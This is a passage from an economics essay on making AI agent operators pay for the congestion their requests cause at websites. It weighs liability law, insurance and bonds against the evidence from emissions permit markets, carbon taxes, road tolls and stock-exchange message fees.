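Liability makes fairly good use of what the harmed party knows. A site knows how slow its server was on a given day, while a regulator would have to ask. But an operator whose agent is about to send a request cannot see the site's queue, and a court will not estimate the harm until months later. A price posted by the site draws on the same local knowledge, and the operator sees it while the agent can still delay the request.

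Operators who each owe a few dollars can pay, but someone whose single mistake redirects many agents may not be able to. For example, the developer of a popular add-on could change one default setting, send thousands of agents to a small site and knock it offline. That developer might have far too little money to cover the loss, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Someone who can lose only $1,000 has little reason to spend more than that to prevent $200,000 of damage.

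The third factor weakens the case for liability most. Suppose 5,000 operators each cause $40 of harm to a website in a year, for a total loss of $200,000. If suing one operator costs $3,000, the site would lose $2,960 on every case it won. Small-claims court is cheaper, but finding the operator and preparing the papers could easily take $40 of someone's time. So the site sues nobody, and each operator's expected damages are zero.

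Suing all 5,000 operators together would be of limited help. Class actions work well when one company has harmed many people a little, because one set of lawyers can represent all the victims. Here there is one victim, the site, and 5,000 defendants. American procedure allows a suit against a class of defendants, but such suits are rare, and the site would still have to find the operators to collect. At $50 for each operator, finding and billing them would cost $250,000, more than the whole loss.

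Shavell's survey shows how wasteful this can be, using the example of a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm and would prevent all of it. If each operator could avoid the $40 of harm by spending 40 cents to spread out its requests, spending $2,000 in total would prevent $200,000 of harm. A believable threat of lawsuits would get operators to do this without anyone having to sue, but the threat isn't believable when suing costs more than it recovers.

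One remedy in the survey is to raise damages when injurers often escape. If the chance of having to pay is q, damages of h/q make the expected payment equal the harm, h. With one operator in 200 facing suit, each loser would owe $8,000, and expected damages would again be $40. The higher award would also justify a lawsuit that costs $3,000. But the site would then want to sue far more than 25 operators, and if it won against 1,000 it would collect $8 million for $200,000 of harm. The court would have to keep reducing the multiple as the number of suits rose. The site would also sue the operators it could identify most easily, so the honest ones would pay for harm done by those that hid. American judges would probably refuse to award 200 times the harm anyway, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm.

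Liability is also expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. Liability's usual advantage over a tax is that these costs arise only after an accident. That advantage is large for rare harms such as explosions, but very small for harms that recur daily, such as a queue that forms every morning.

Congestion therefore resembles the pollution that Shavell thought the state should control in advance, though regulators also make mistakes. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), both approaches fall short, regulation because the regulator knows too little about the risk and liability because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay. Shavell's 2011 model combines liability with a tax that covers only the part of the harm that lawsuits would miss. If one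 operator in 200 were sued for ordinary damages, lawsuits would supply 20 cents of the $40 incentive and the tax would supply the other $39.80.

### What courts have said about unwanted visitors

American sites have mostly relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California applied it to a company whose software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day to compare auctions. These visits were at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. The judge ordered the company to stop, partly because others would copy it if the court allowed this, and together they could overwhelm the site.

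That argument suits congestion well, because it considers what happens when everyone does the same. But the order banned the visits instead of setting a price for them, which let eBay refuse even visits that were worth more than the harm they did.

Three years later the California Supreme Court narrowed the tort. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. Intel complained that its staff had lost time, but the court held, by four votes to three, that this wasn't enough because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. It distinguished his emails from bulk email and web robots that burden a system by their quantity.

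Under *Hamidi*, a site that agents have slowed down may still have a claim. But an operator responsible for one five-thousandth of the load could reply that its own requests caused no measurable impairment. The maintainers who spent hours reading worthless bug reports would have a weaker case, because their computers worked perfectly and what they lost was time.

The latest important case, Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, concerns agents directly but has little to do with congestion. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

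The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user is the one visiting Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They limited the ruling to the facts of this case, left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its provider's servers.

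If courts extended this reasoning to congestion, responsibility would move from one company that is worth suing to thousands of users who are not. The federal law also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, 125 times what each operator in the example causes. A site's spending on defences might reach that threshold sooner than its losses from congestion would. The trial judge had counted the hours that Amazon's employees spent on tools to block Comet, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such costs qualify.

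In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves those users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. He thinks server owners need some legal power to fend off hostile traffic but tend to claim more of it than they need, and that people could face serious liability for failing to check whether each site they visit allows their software.

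On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon began to block Meta's Muse agent on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint the next day. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

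Contracts can fix damages in advance, which makes them useful for dealing with congestion. Since November 2024, the terms of the social network X have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks its rules and views more than a million posts in a day. That comes to 1.5 cents a post, and X would not have to prove its loss from each one. Courts generally enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the loss. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and agreement is easier to show for Amazon's account holders than for visitors to a free weather site.

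### What European law covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

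A slow website is none of these. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property, does not by itself trigger liability. Companies cannot claim under the directive, and nobody can claim for property used only for professional purposes. The volunteer, as a private person, might have a claim if a faulty agent wiped private files from the server, but not if agents that were working properly slowed it down. A claim also requires a defect, and an agent that fetches a forecast at seven is doing what its maker intended.

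A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made some claims easier to prove, but it would not have added congestion to the losses people can claim for, and agents that load web pages would rarely have counted as high-risk.

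National law therefore decides most of these cases. German tort law generally excludes pure economic loss unless the injurer broke a protective law or acted intentionally, while French law is more open to such claims. A French site would still have to show who caused its loss and decide whether a $40 loss justified a lawsuit.

### Sharing the bill

One proposed fix is to divide the damages in proportion to each operator's activity. California's highest court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. An operator that sent 2% of the requests to a crowded site would likewise owe 2% of the loss, and nobody would have to show whose request delayed whom.

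A proportional share can be much too small when a server is nearly full. At 95 requests a second, dividing the total waiting time at the weather site among the senders charges each request for the average wait of 0.2 seconds. That comes to 11 cents per 1,000 requests, when the right charge is $2.11. Proportional liability therefore collects enough to compensate the victims but gives operators only about a nineteenth of the right incentive. Making each operator pay for the whole excess, as Segerson proposed for river pollution, would correct the incentive but collect far more than the loss.

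Another fix is to reduce the number of defendants. The law sometimes holds one party liable for the acts of another it can control, as it does with employers and their staff. If hosting companies were liable in this way and all 5,000 operators used the same one, the site could bring a single suit for $200,000, which is enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The company could then bill its customers or slow their agents down. This seems the most practical fix for small harms, though it doesn't cover agents that people run on their own computers.

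Compulsory insurance, like car insurance, deals with injurers who cannot pay. It can also turn liability into something close to a price. An insurer that can see how many requests an agent sends, and whether it obeys instructions to wait, can charge a premium equal to the expected damages. If the insurer can't see this, Shavell's survey predicts that it will usually sell only partial cover, so the customer still has some reason to be careful. But if no site ever sues for $40, the insurer has nothing to pay out, and the premium gives operators no reason to hold back.

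A bond posted in advance solves that problem better. American coal companies have to post one before they start surface mining, and they lose it if they don't restore the land. An operator could deposit $100 and forfeit $40 after causing $40 of harm, without the site having to sue. At an interest rate of 5%, the deposit would cost the operator $5 a year. An agent that visits a thousand sites could hardly post a separate bond at each, so a delivery network or a similar body would have to hold the deposits. Someone independent would also have to decide on deductions. If the deductions were automatic, the bond would work much like a prepaid access fee.

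### When every claim arrives at once

Some economists hope that insurance will do more than compensate victims. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect companies to compete by guaranteeing the results of their AI agents, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also want liability rules that make companies bear rare, very large losses, which private insurers find hardest to cover. They want these rules because a company that deploys agents without checking them keeps the gains and leaves others with much of the risk.

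Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose 5,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of causing $40,000 of damage. An insurer can expect 50 claims, or $2 million, and if the accidents are unrelated it will almost never face more than 75. So it needs about $1 million in reserve on top of the premiums. If holding that reserve costs 5% a year, it adds $10 to each operator's $400 premium.

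Now suppose all 5,000 agents use the same add-on and fail together. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims. In the other year there are 5,000, and the insurer owes $200 million. The expected loss is still $400 per operator, but holding enough money to pay every claim adds about $2,000 to each premium. The insurer is more likely to exclude the risk or cap its payouts, and many operators would rather go uninsured than pay six times their expected damages. Copies of one model that make the same choice, as in the road and server experiments, create this kind of risk.

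After many insurers stopped covering terrorism following the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress agreed in 2002 to pay part of any very large insured loss. A similar guarantee for agents would protect victims, but if operators didn't pay for it, they would have less reason to avoid a shared failure. The state could charge each operator for its expected harm of $400 a year, and charge less if its agents ran on different software or at staggered times. Operators would pay before any accident, so the charge wouldn't depend on their being able to find $40,000 afterwards.

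## What have emissions taxes and permit markets achieved?

Governments have charged polluters by the ton for more than thirty years, without requiring proof of damage in court. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and by 2023 there were 73 carbon taxes and permit markets worldwide. Most schemes that researchers have evaluated reduced emissions, typically by 5% to 20%. Several later had problems, mainly because they had too many permits or governments changed the rules.

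### The average effect of a carbon price

Emissions can fall after a tax begins for other reasons, such as a recession or cheaper gas. Evaluators therefore look for a comparison group. Suppose emissions from taxed factories fall from 100 to 85, while emissions from similar untaxed factories fall from 100 to 92. Without the tax, the taxed factories' emissions would probably have fallen to 92 too, so the estimated effect of the tax is a cut from 92 to 85, or 7.6%, rather than 15%.

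Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, searched 16,748 papers for evaluations that estimated the effect of a carbon price on emissions. They found 80, covering 21 schemes, and converted each result to the percentage gap between actual emissions and estimated emissions without a carbon price. The average cut was 10.4%. The cut was statistically significant in 17 schemes, where it ranged from 5% to 21%.

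These figures are probably too high, because journals prefer clear results and small studies tend to get them only when chance exaggerates the effect. When the reviewers kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30% of the total, the average emissions cut fell to 6.8% and the range to 4–15%.

An earlier review by the political scientist Jessica Green (2021) found that carbon pricing cut emissions by 0% to 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues present their result as much larger, but it measures a lasting gap between emissions with and without pricing. A cut of 2% a year comes to nearly 10% after five years, so the two reviews disagree less than they seem to.

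The schemes with the highest prices did not achieve the largest cuts. The table gives average prices in 2010 US dollars and effects before the correction for publication bias.

| Scheme | Price per tonne | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| RGGI (power stations in the north-eastern US) | $3 | −21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot markets | $8 or less | −13.1% |
| EU permit market | $20 | −7.3% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | −5.4% |

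Cutting emissions was probably cheaper in China, where firms had faced fewer earlier charges on fuel, and even a low carbon price may have led them to expect stricter rules. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) began just as shale gas was becoming cheap, so power companies had another reason to burn less coal. Whether a scheme was a tax or a permit market did not explain why some cut emissions more than others.

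Within one place, a higher price cuts emissions more. In studies of fuel prices, a 1% rise reduces fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. But fewer than ten studies cover carbon pricing schemes that averaged more than $30 a tonne, so there is little evidence on high prices. A later study in *Science* by Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) found 63 unusually large drops in emissions across 41 countries. Most followed several policies introduced together, so a price may work best alongside other measures.

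### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

In 1995 the United States opened the first large permit market, to reduce the sulphur dioxide that caused acid rain. Each permit allowed a coal-burning power station to emit one ton, and owners could sell spare permits or save them for later years. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that nearly everyone complied, because monitors measured emissions continuously and owners paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton without a permit. Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity.

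Part of that fall would have happened anyway. The government had stopped setting railway rates, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail transport and the rest to the permit market. They report that the market cost at least 15% and perhaps 90% less than conventional regulation would have, depending on which rules the government would have chosen. A rule requiring every plant to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the smoke, would have given owners no reason to switch to cleaner coal.

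The market's weakness was that a permit could be used anywhere in the country, while the harm depended on how many people lived downwind. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the market saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform limit. It also found that damage to health was $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, higher than if each plant had kept to its own permits. Power stations in the thinly populated West had sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. The two estimates cover different sets of plants, so they do not show that trading did more harm than good.

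The market eventually collapsed, also because of location. In 2005 the government issued a rule that required many plants to surrender extra permits for each ton, and the permit price rose above $1,200. Federal law obliges each state to prevent pollution that spoils its neighbours' air, and in July 2008 an appeals court struck down the rule because it let plants trade across state lines regardless of where the pollution went. The price fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules set limits state by state, which left the national permits almost useless, and by 2012 they sold for 56 cents.

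Emissions kept falling under the other rules, to 5.1 million tons in 2010, about half the 2004 level. The collapse therefore harmed permit holders more than air quality, but companies may be slower to invest in the next market a government creates.

### Too many permits in Europe

The European Union's permit market, which opened in 2005, covers carbon dioxide from power stations, factories and flights within Europe. Most plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, and independent verifiers check the annual reports. Unlike sulphur dioxide, carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

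Governments issued the first permits before they had reliable figures for emissions. In spring 2006 the first verified totals showed that companies had more permits than they needed. Within weeks the price fell from about €30 to less than half that. Companies couldn't carry the permits over into the next period, so the price was close to zero by the end of 2007. The recession that followed reduced output, and by 2013 the surplus had reached about two billion permits, roughly a year's emissions, and the price was around €5.

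Even so, the market reduced some firms' emissions. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin and colleagues compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in output.

Since 2019 a reserve has automatically adjusted the supply of permits. It absorbs permits when too many are in circulation and releases them when supply is tight, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). For example, if companies hold 1.5 billion spare permits, the reserve withholds 24% of that number, or 360 million, from the next year's auctions. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled more than three billion permits held in the reserve. The price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023, helped by stricter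 climate targets.

In 2026 the EU started to loosen the system again. Until now it has cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million, but negotiators agreed in October to raise that threshold to 700 million, according to EUROMETAL's *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS* (2026). Up to 300 million more permits could therefore return to the market. Other changes would let companies keep free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). By November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) had called the weaker reform a risk to the EU's 2040 climate target.

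A second market, for heating and road fuel, is due in 2028 and already has a safeguard against high prices. If the price passes €45, its reserve will release 40 million extra permits, twice as many as the earlier plan allowed (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026). An automatic rule can correct for a bad forecast, but governments can still change the rule when the price becomes a burden.

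### Los Angeles runs short

RECLAIM, a permit market for nitrogen and sulphur oxides in the Los Angeles area, began in 1994 with about 400 plants. The largest had continuous monitors. The cap started well above actual emissions and fell each year, so permits were cheap at first and few companies bought the pollution controls they would need later.

In 2000 RECLAIM's cap began to bind, just as an electricity crisis forced old gas-fired power stations to run much harder. Companies had no saved permits to use, because RECLAIM didn't allow banking, and pollution controls take a year or more to install. The average price of a nitrogen-oxide permit rose from about $4,000 a ton to more than $40,000. In 2001 the regulator took the large power stations out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each excess ton instead, in effect adding a price ceiling after the crisis had begun.

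In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (2012), Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur compared RECLAIM plants with similar Californian plants under ordinary limits. Emissions fell by about 20% more at the RECLAIM plants. The study did not find that plants in poor or mostly non-white neighbourhoods bought permits and carried on polluting, as critics had feared. The fear was still reasonable, because a related Los Angeles scheme let oil companies scrap old cars instead of capturing the fumes from their tanker terminals. The region's air got cleaner on average, but people near the terminals went on breathing the fumes.

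### A tax that worked and lost its support

The Canadian province of British Columbia began taxing carbon in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and had raised the rate to C$80 by 2024. Because a litre of petrol releases practically the same amount of carbon dioxide in any car, the province could tax the fuel without monitoring emissions. It collected the tax from fuel wholesalers, who passed it on in the pump price.

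On average, studies estimate that British Columbia's carbon tax cut emissions by 5.4%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 9.6%. Most of the studies cover the early years, when the tax was 30 dollars a tonne or less. At first the province returned all the money through lower income and business taxes and payments to poorer households. Drivers saw the tax whenever they bought fuel, but the tax cuts were much less visible. The province ended the tax for consumers on 1 April 2025, the same day Canada's federal government stopped requiring one. Large industrial plants still pay for their emissions under a separate system.

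Australia had repealed its carbon tax in 2014, after two years. Neither government's reason was that the tax had failed to reduce emissions. A tax that appears on millions of household bills needs voters' continued support, which a good evaluation doesn't guarantee.

### A randomized trial in Surat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run with the state regulator and covered 318 coal-burning plants, most of them in textiles. The regulator put 162 plants, chosen at random, into a market for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, and left the other 156 under the existing limits. Both groups had to install continuous dust monitors.

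The market had several safeguards:

- Permits expired after four to six weeks, so a surplus could not build up.
- The regulator bought back unused permits at 5 rupees per kilogram of dust and sold unlimited extra ones at 100 rupees.
- Each plant posted a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees, and lost 200 rupees of it for every kilogram it emitted without a permit.
- When a monitor sent no data, the regulator filled the gap with a high estimate, and the estimate became harsher as more data went missing.

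The plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less dust than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, while only 66% of them had met the ordinary limits before the trial. One plant that had not posted its deposit exceeded its permits by 3,260 kilograms in the first period. The regulator closed it for two weeks, and it paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

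Trading also made the reductions cheaper. Greenstone and colleagues give the example of two plants, under invented names, that are each allowed to emit 1,090 kilograms a month. Removing one more kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles 14 rupees. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Polyfilm cuts its emissions to 366 kilograms and sells 724 permits to Mahadev, which emits 1,814. Their combined emissions stay the same, and together they gain about 3,800 rupees (roughly $50). Across all the plants, the researchers estimate that the market reduced the running costs of pollution control by 11% for the same level of emissions.

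A monitor cost about $5,000 a year, far more than the $648 a year that a plant would save on pollution control if it joined the market and cut its emissions by 30%. The market was still worthwhile because the dust kills people. The researchers estimated that the longer lives were worth at least 25 times the cost of the whole scheme.

In an earlier trial, installing monitors alone did not reduce emissions, because the law allowed penalties based only on measurements that inspectors took in person. That rule still applied to plants outside the market during the main trial. Therefore, a stricter cap, automatic fines and trading together produced the 20% to 30% cut, and automatic fines alone might have achieved much of it.

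The regulator set its first cap, 280 tons a month, by assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and polluted up to the legal limit. Once the monitors provided better figures, the regulator lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons within a few months, whereas Europe took more than a decade to deal with its permit surplus.

Chile had tried a particulate market earlier, but its regulator could not measure emissions and counted boiler capacity instead. A plant that installed a filter therefore got no credit for the dust it removed. Later, many plants switched to natural gas because it had become cheaper, and the market closed. Gujarat has since expanded its scheme to a second city, and the state of Maharashtra is preparing a market for sulphur dioxide. But *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* quotes a warning that these markets may take years to make an appreciable difference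 across India.

### Fraud, and pollution that moves

The most expensive fraud in Europe's carbon market involved value-added tax rather than false measurements. In 2008 and 2009 criminals bought permits tax-free from other countries, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared without paying it to the state. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the loss at about €5 billion. Permits suited this fraud because they were valuable, existed only as computer entries, and could be transferred in seconds. In January 2011 thieves broke into several national registries and stole about two million permits, and the European Commission temporarily stopped transfers.

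Schemes that pay for reductions encourage a different kind of cheating. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, some chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying their waste gases. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the Russian plants they studied produced more waste gas than ever once they could earn credits for destroying it.

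Credits can also pay for things that would have happened anyway. Raphael Calel and colleagues estimate in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021) that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that companies would have built without them. The EU will face this problem again if it accepts international credits from 2036.

A third risk is leakage, the movement of a charged activity to places or forms that the charge does not reach. Europe has long given factories free permits for fear that the factories would move abroad. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage in trade data. Colmer and colleagues found no sign that French firms had bought more from unregulated suppliers. But permits were cheap in the years these studies covered, and many were free, so the results are weak evidence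 of what a price of €100 would do.

Electricity generation can shift to places outside a permit scheme more easily than factories can move. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff report in *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018) that when RGGI made coal power more expensive in the north-eastern states, gas-fired plants in neighbouring states outside the scheme increased their output. Part of RGGI's large measured cut may therefore have been emissions that moved to those states.

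### Agents compared with chimneys

| | Emissions | Agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of counting | About $5,000 per plant a year in Surat | Almost nothing, since servers log requests |
| Who gets the bill | The owner of the plant | Often unknown |
| Harm from one more unit | The same anywhere for carbon dioxide, but dependent on place for sulphur dioxide | Depends on the site and the minute |
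| Time needed to cut back | Often a year or more for new equipment | Minutes for a change of settings |

Emissions schemes give good reason to think operators would respond to a charge, but we can't use them to predict how large the response would be. The average cut of 7% to 10% comes from power stations, factories and households that would have to replace expensive equipment to cut emissions much further. An agent's operator can change a setting at once, and much automated traffic, such as repeat visits to unchanged pages, is worth little to its sender. A small charge might cut such traffic by far more than 10%, or not at all if the bill is too small to notice.

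The deposits and automatic fines in Surat's permit market would suit agents, but they worked because the regulator knew the owner and address of every plant. An agent operator can change names far more easily than a factory can. The market's rule for missing data is also hard to copy. A website could charge every unsigned request at the highest rate, but most unsigned visitors to an ordinary site may be people. The rule would work better on an interface built only for software, such as Crossref's.

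A tax on tokens or computing power could be collected from the handful of developers who supply the models that most agents use, much as British Columbia collected its tax from a few wholesalers. But the same number of tokens can lead to one request or a thousand, whereas a litre of petrol has a fixed carbon content. The tax would repeat Chile's mistake, because operators would get no credit for spreading out requests or reusing saved pages.

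A permit valid on any website would ignore differences in the harm that requests cause. America's sulphur permits had the same flaw with emissions, and trading them raised the damage to health by 1.8%. The problem would be worse for websites, because the right charge for a request to the weather site varies 190-fold within a day. Surat's market is a better model than Europe's carbon market because its permits applied to one city and soon expired, though permits for a busy server would have to expire within minutes. Surat's plants were also close enough together, 11 kilometres apart on average, that it hardly mattered which of them emitted the dust.

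Site owners have an advantage over environmental regulators because they can set a cap without forecasting traffic. The weather site can answer 100 requests a second, and its owner can base a cap on that figure. A government that capped agent traffic nationally would have to forecast it, as European governments did with emissions in 2005. That would be very hard at the moment, because DataDome's count of requests from AI-operated browsers more than quadrupled between August and September 2026.

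Agents also move more like electricity than factories, since an add-on's author can redirect all its users' agents by changing one line. The operator's location matters less, because a site can charge visitors from any country.

Paying operators to send fewer requests would be even riskier. The Russian factories had to run equipment to produce extra waste gas, while an operator could create a thousand needless agents in an afternoon and collect payment for switching them off. A charge on each request wouldn't reward operators for creating needless agents.

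Testing a charge should be much easier for agents than for factories. The Surat trial followed almost a decade of work on monitors, rules and a trading platform. A delivery network could choose at random which hours or sites carry a charge and compare the traffic and waiting times in its logs. It would also have to check whether agents had moved to the hours and sites without a charge, since that would make the charge look more effective than it was.

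## What happened when roads, exchanges and blockchains charged for congestion?

Drivers slow one another down much as agents do at a crowded website, so it makes sense for a toll, unlike a carbon tax, to vary by the hour. Stock exchanges and blockchains resemble agent traffic more closely than roads do, because most of their users are programs. In all three cases, a charge could change traffic within weeks or even minutes. But a Canadian fee on trading messages also made trading more expensive for other investors, and very low fees on one blockchain let bots knock it offline.

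### Stockholm turns its charge on, off and on again

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers for crossing into or out of the inner city. Cameras read number plates at 18 points, and each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time, up to a maximum of €6 a day. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, reports that traffic across the boundary fell by 22%. Delays on the main approach roads fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the evening.

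The charge began as a seven-month trial. When the trial ended, traffic immediately returned to within 5–10% of its old level. When the charge resumed in August 2007, traffic fell to about its level during the trial and stayed there. This is unusually clear evidence that the charge caused the fall, because a recession or a new railway is unlikely to have started and stopped on the same dates.

In a survey, commuters who had moved to public transport accounted for about ten percentage points of the drop in trips. Shopping and leisure trips that people had combined, dropped or taken elsewhere accounted for six, and deliveries, taxis and tradespeople for another five. Very few drivers had switched to the free bypass around the city.

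Raising the charge later reduced traffic much less than introducing it had. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that when the peak rate rose by 75% in 2016, to €3.50, peak traffic across the boundary fell by only about 5%. The drivers who cared most about money had probably already stopped making the trip by car in 2006. People may also react more strongly when something stops being free than when its price rises.

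Peak crossings by privately owned cars fell by 12%, while those by company cars, which made up about a quarter of the traffic, rose by 4%, because the employer pays the charge and Swedish tax rules don't pass it on to the driver. Something similar could happen with agents. A user who pays a flat monthly subscription has no reason to ask for fewer briefings when the operator's bill goes up. But the operator can reduce the number of requests made for each briefing, while an employer can do little about the route an employee drives to work.

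Börjesson and Kristoffersson conclude that adjusting the charge from day to day would have little effect on traffic. That seems right for commuters, who can't easily change their working hours because of that day's toll, but their conclusion is weak evidence about agents, which can check a price before every request.

### New York's toll also helps drivers who don't pay it

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan below 60th Street in the daytime. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with other American cities, and estimates that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated a 15% increase for the first two months. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that 11% fewer vehicles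 entered the zone in November 2025 than forecasters would have expected without a toll.

Speeds also rose on many roads outside the zone, because people driving to Manhattan had been using those roads too. Each untolled trip saved only a little time, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the benefit to drivers. Speeds on roads within the Bronx, however, fell by 2.5% in the first two months. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that ambulances responded faster. Gioino (2026), in *New York’s congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*, put the improvement at about a minute.

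A toll raises speeds more when the road is close to jamming. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar amounts of traffic, but speeds rose by over five miles an hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel, because the bridge had been at the point where a few extra cars slow everyone down. Similarly, cutting the weather site's traffic from 95 requests a second to 90 halves the average wait from 0.2 seconds to 0.1, while cutting it from 50 to 45 would save about 0.002 seconds.

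New York's congestion toll raised $562 million in 2025 to finance public transport (TTNews, *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*). In February 2025 the federal government ordered the state to end the toll. On 3 March 2026 a federal judge ruled that order unlawful but did not bar future attempts (6sqft, *Congestion pricing lives on*, 2026). The government appealed in June, arguing among other things that an agency may revoke an approval it has given (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). At the end of November the appeal was still undecided and drivers were still paying the toll (Meyer and Colon, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*, 2026).

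### Canada charges for every message

Most of the messages that reach a stock exchange don't lead to a trade. Many come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share all day. A market maker might offer to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, and it earns the difference, called the spread, for being ready to trade whenever someone else wants to. When news arrives, it has to cancel both offers and post new ones quickly. If it is slow, a faster trader will buy at the old price and the market maker will lose money.

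These messages cost money to process and monitor. On 1 April 2012, the body that polices Canada's stock markets began to recover part of its costs by charging for each message, including cancellations, instead of only for trades. The charge that month was about $0.00022 per message. A market maker that sent 100 messages for each trade would have paid 2.2 cents per trade, on an order that typically earned a rebate of more than 60 cents from the exchange.

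Even so, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) found in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%. They think uncertainty about the charge made the response larger. The regulator divided its costs among traders according to their share of all messages, so nobody sending a message in April knew what it would cost.

Market makers updated their offers less often and widened the spread to protect themselves. The 2013 draft estimated that spreads rose 9% on average and found no clear change in what small investors paid when they accepted a quoted price. A later version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, estimated a 13% rise, with small investors paying spreads 9% wider. For large investors who traded at quoted prices, the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the price they got grew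 by almost 29%. These are percentages of a small cost, not of the share price. Both versions found fewer messages and wider spreads, but the effect on small investors evidently depends on the method.

The fee made senders pay for the work their messages caused, but it ignored the benefit that some of those messages brought to other people. If a message causes 1 cent of work for others and saves them 3 cents through better prices, a charge of 1 cent discourages such messages even though they leave others better off. The right charge is the harm minus the benefit, which in this example is minus 2 cents.

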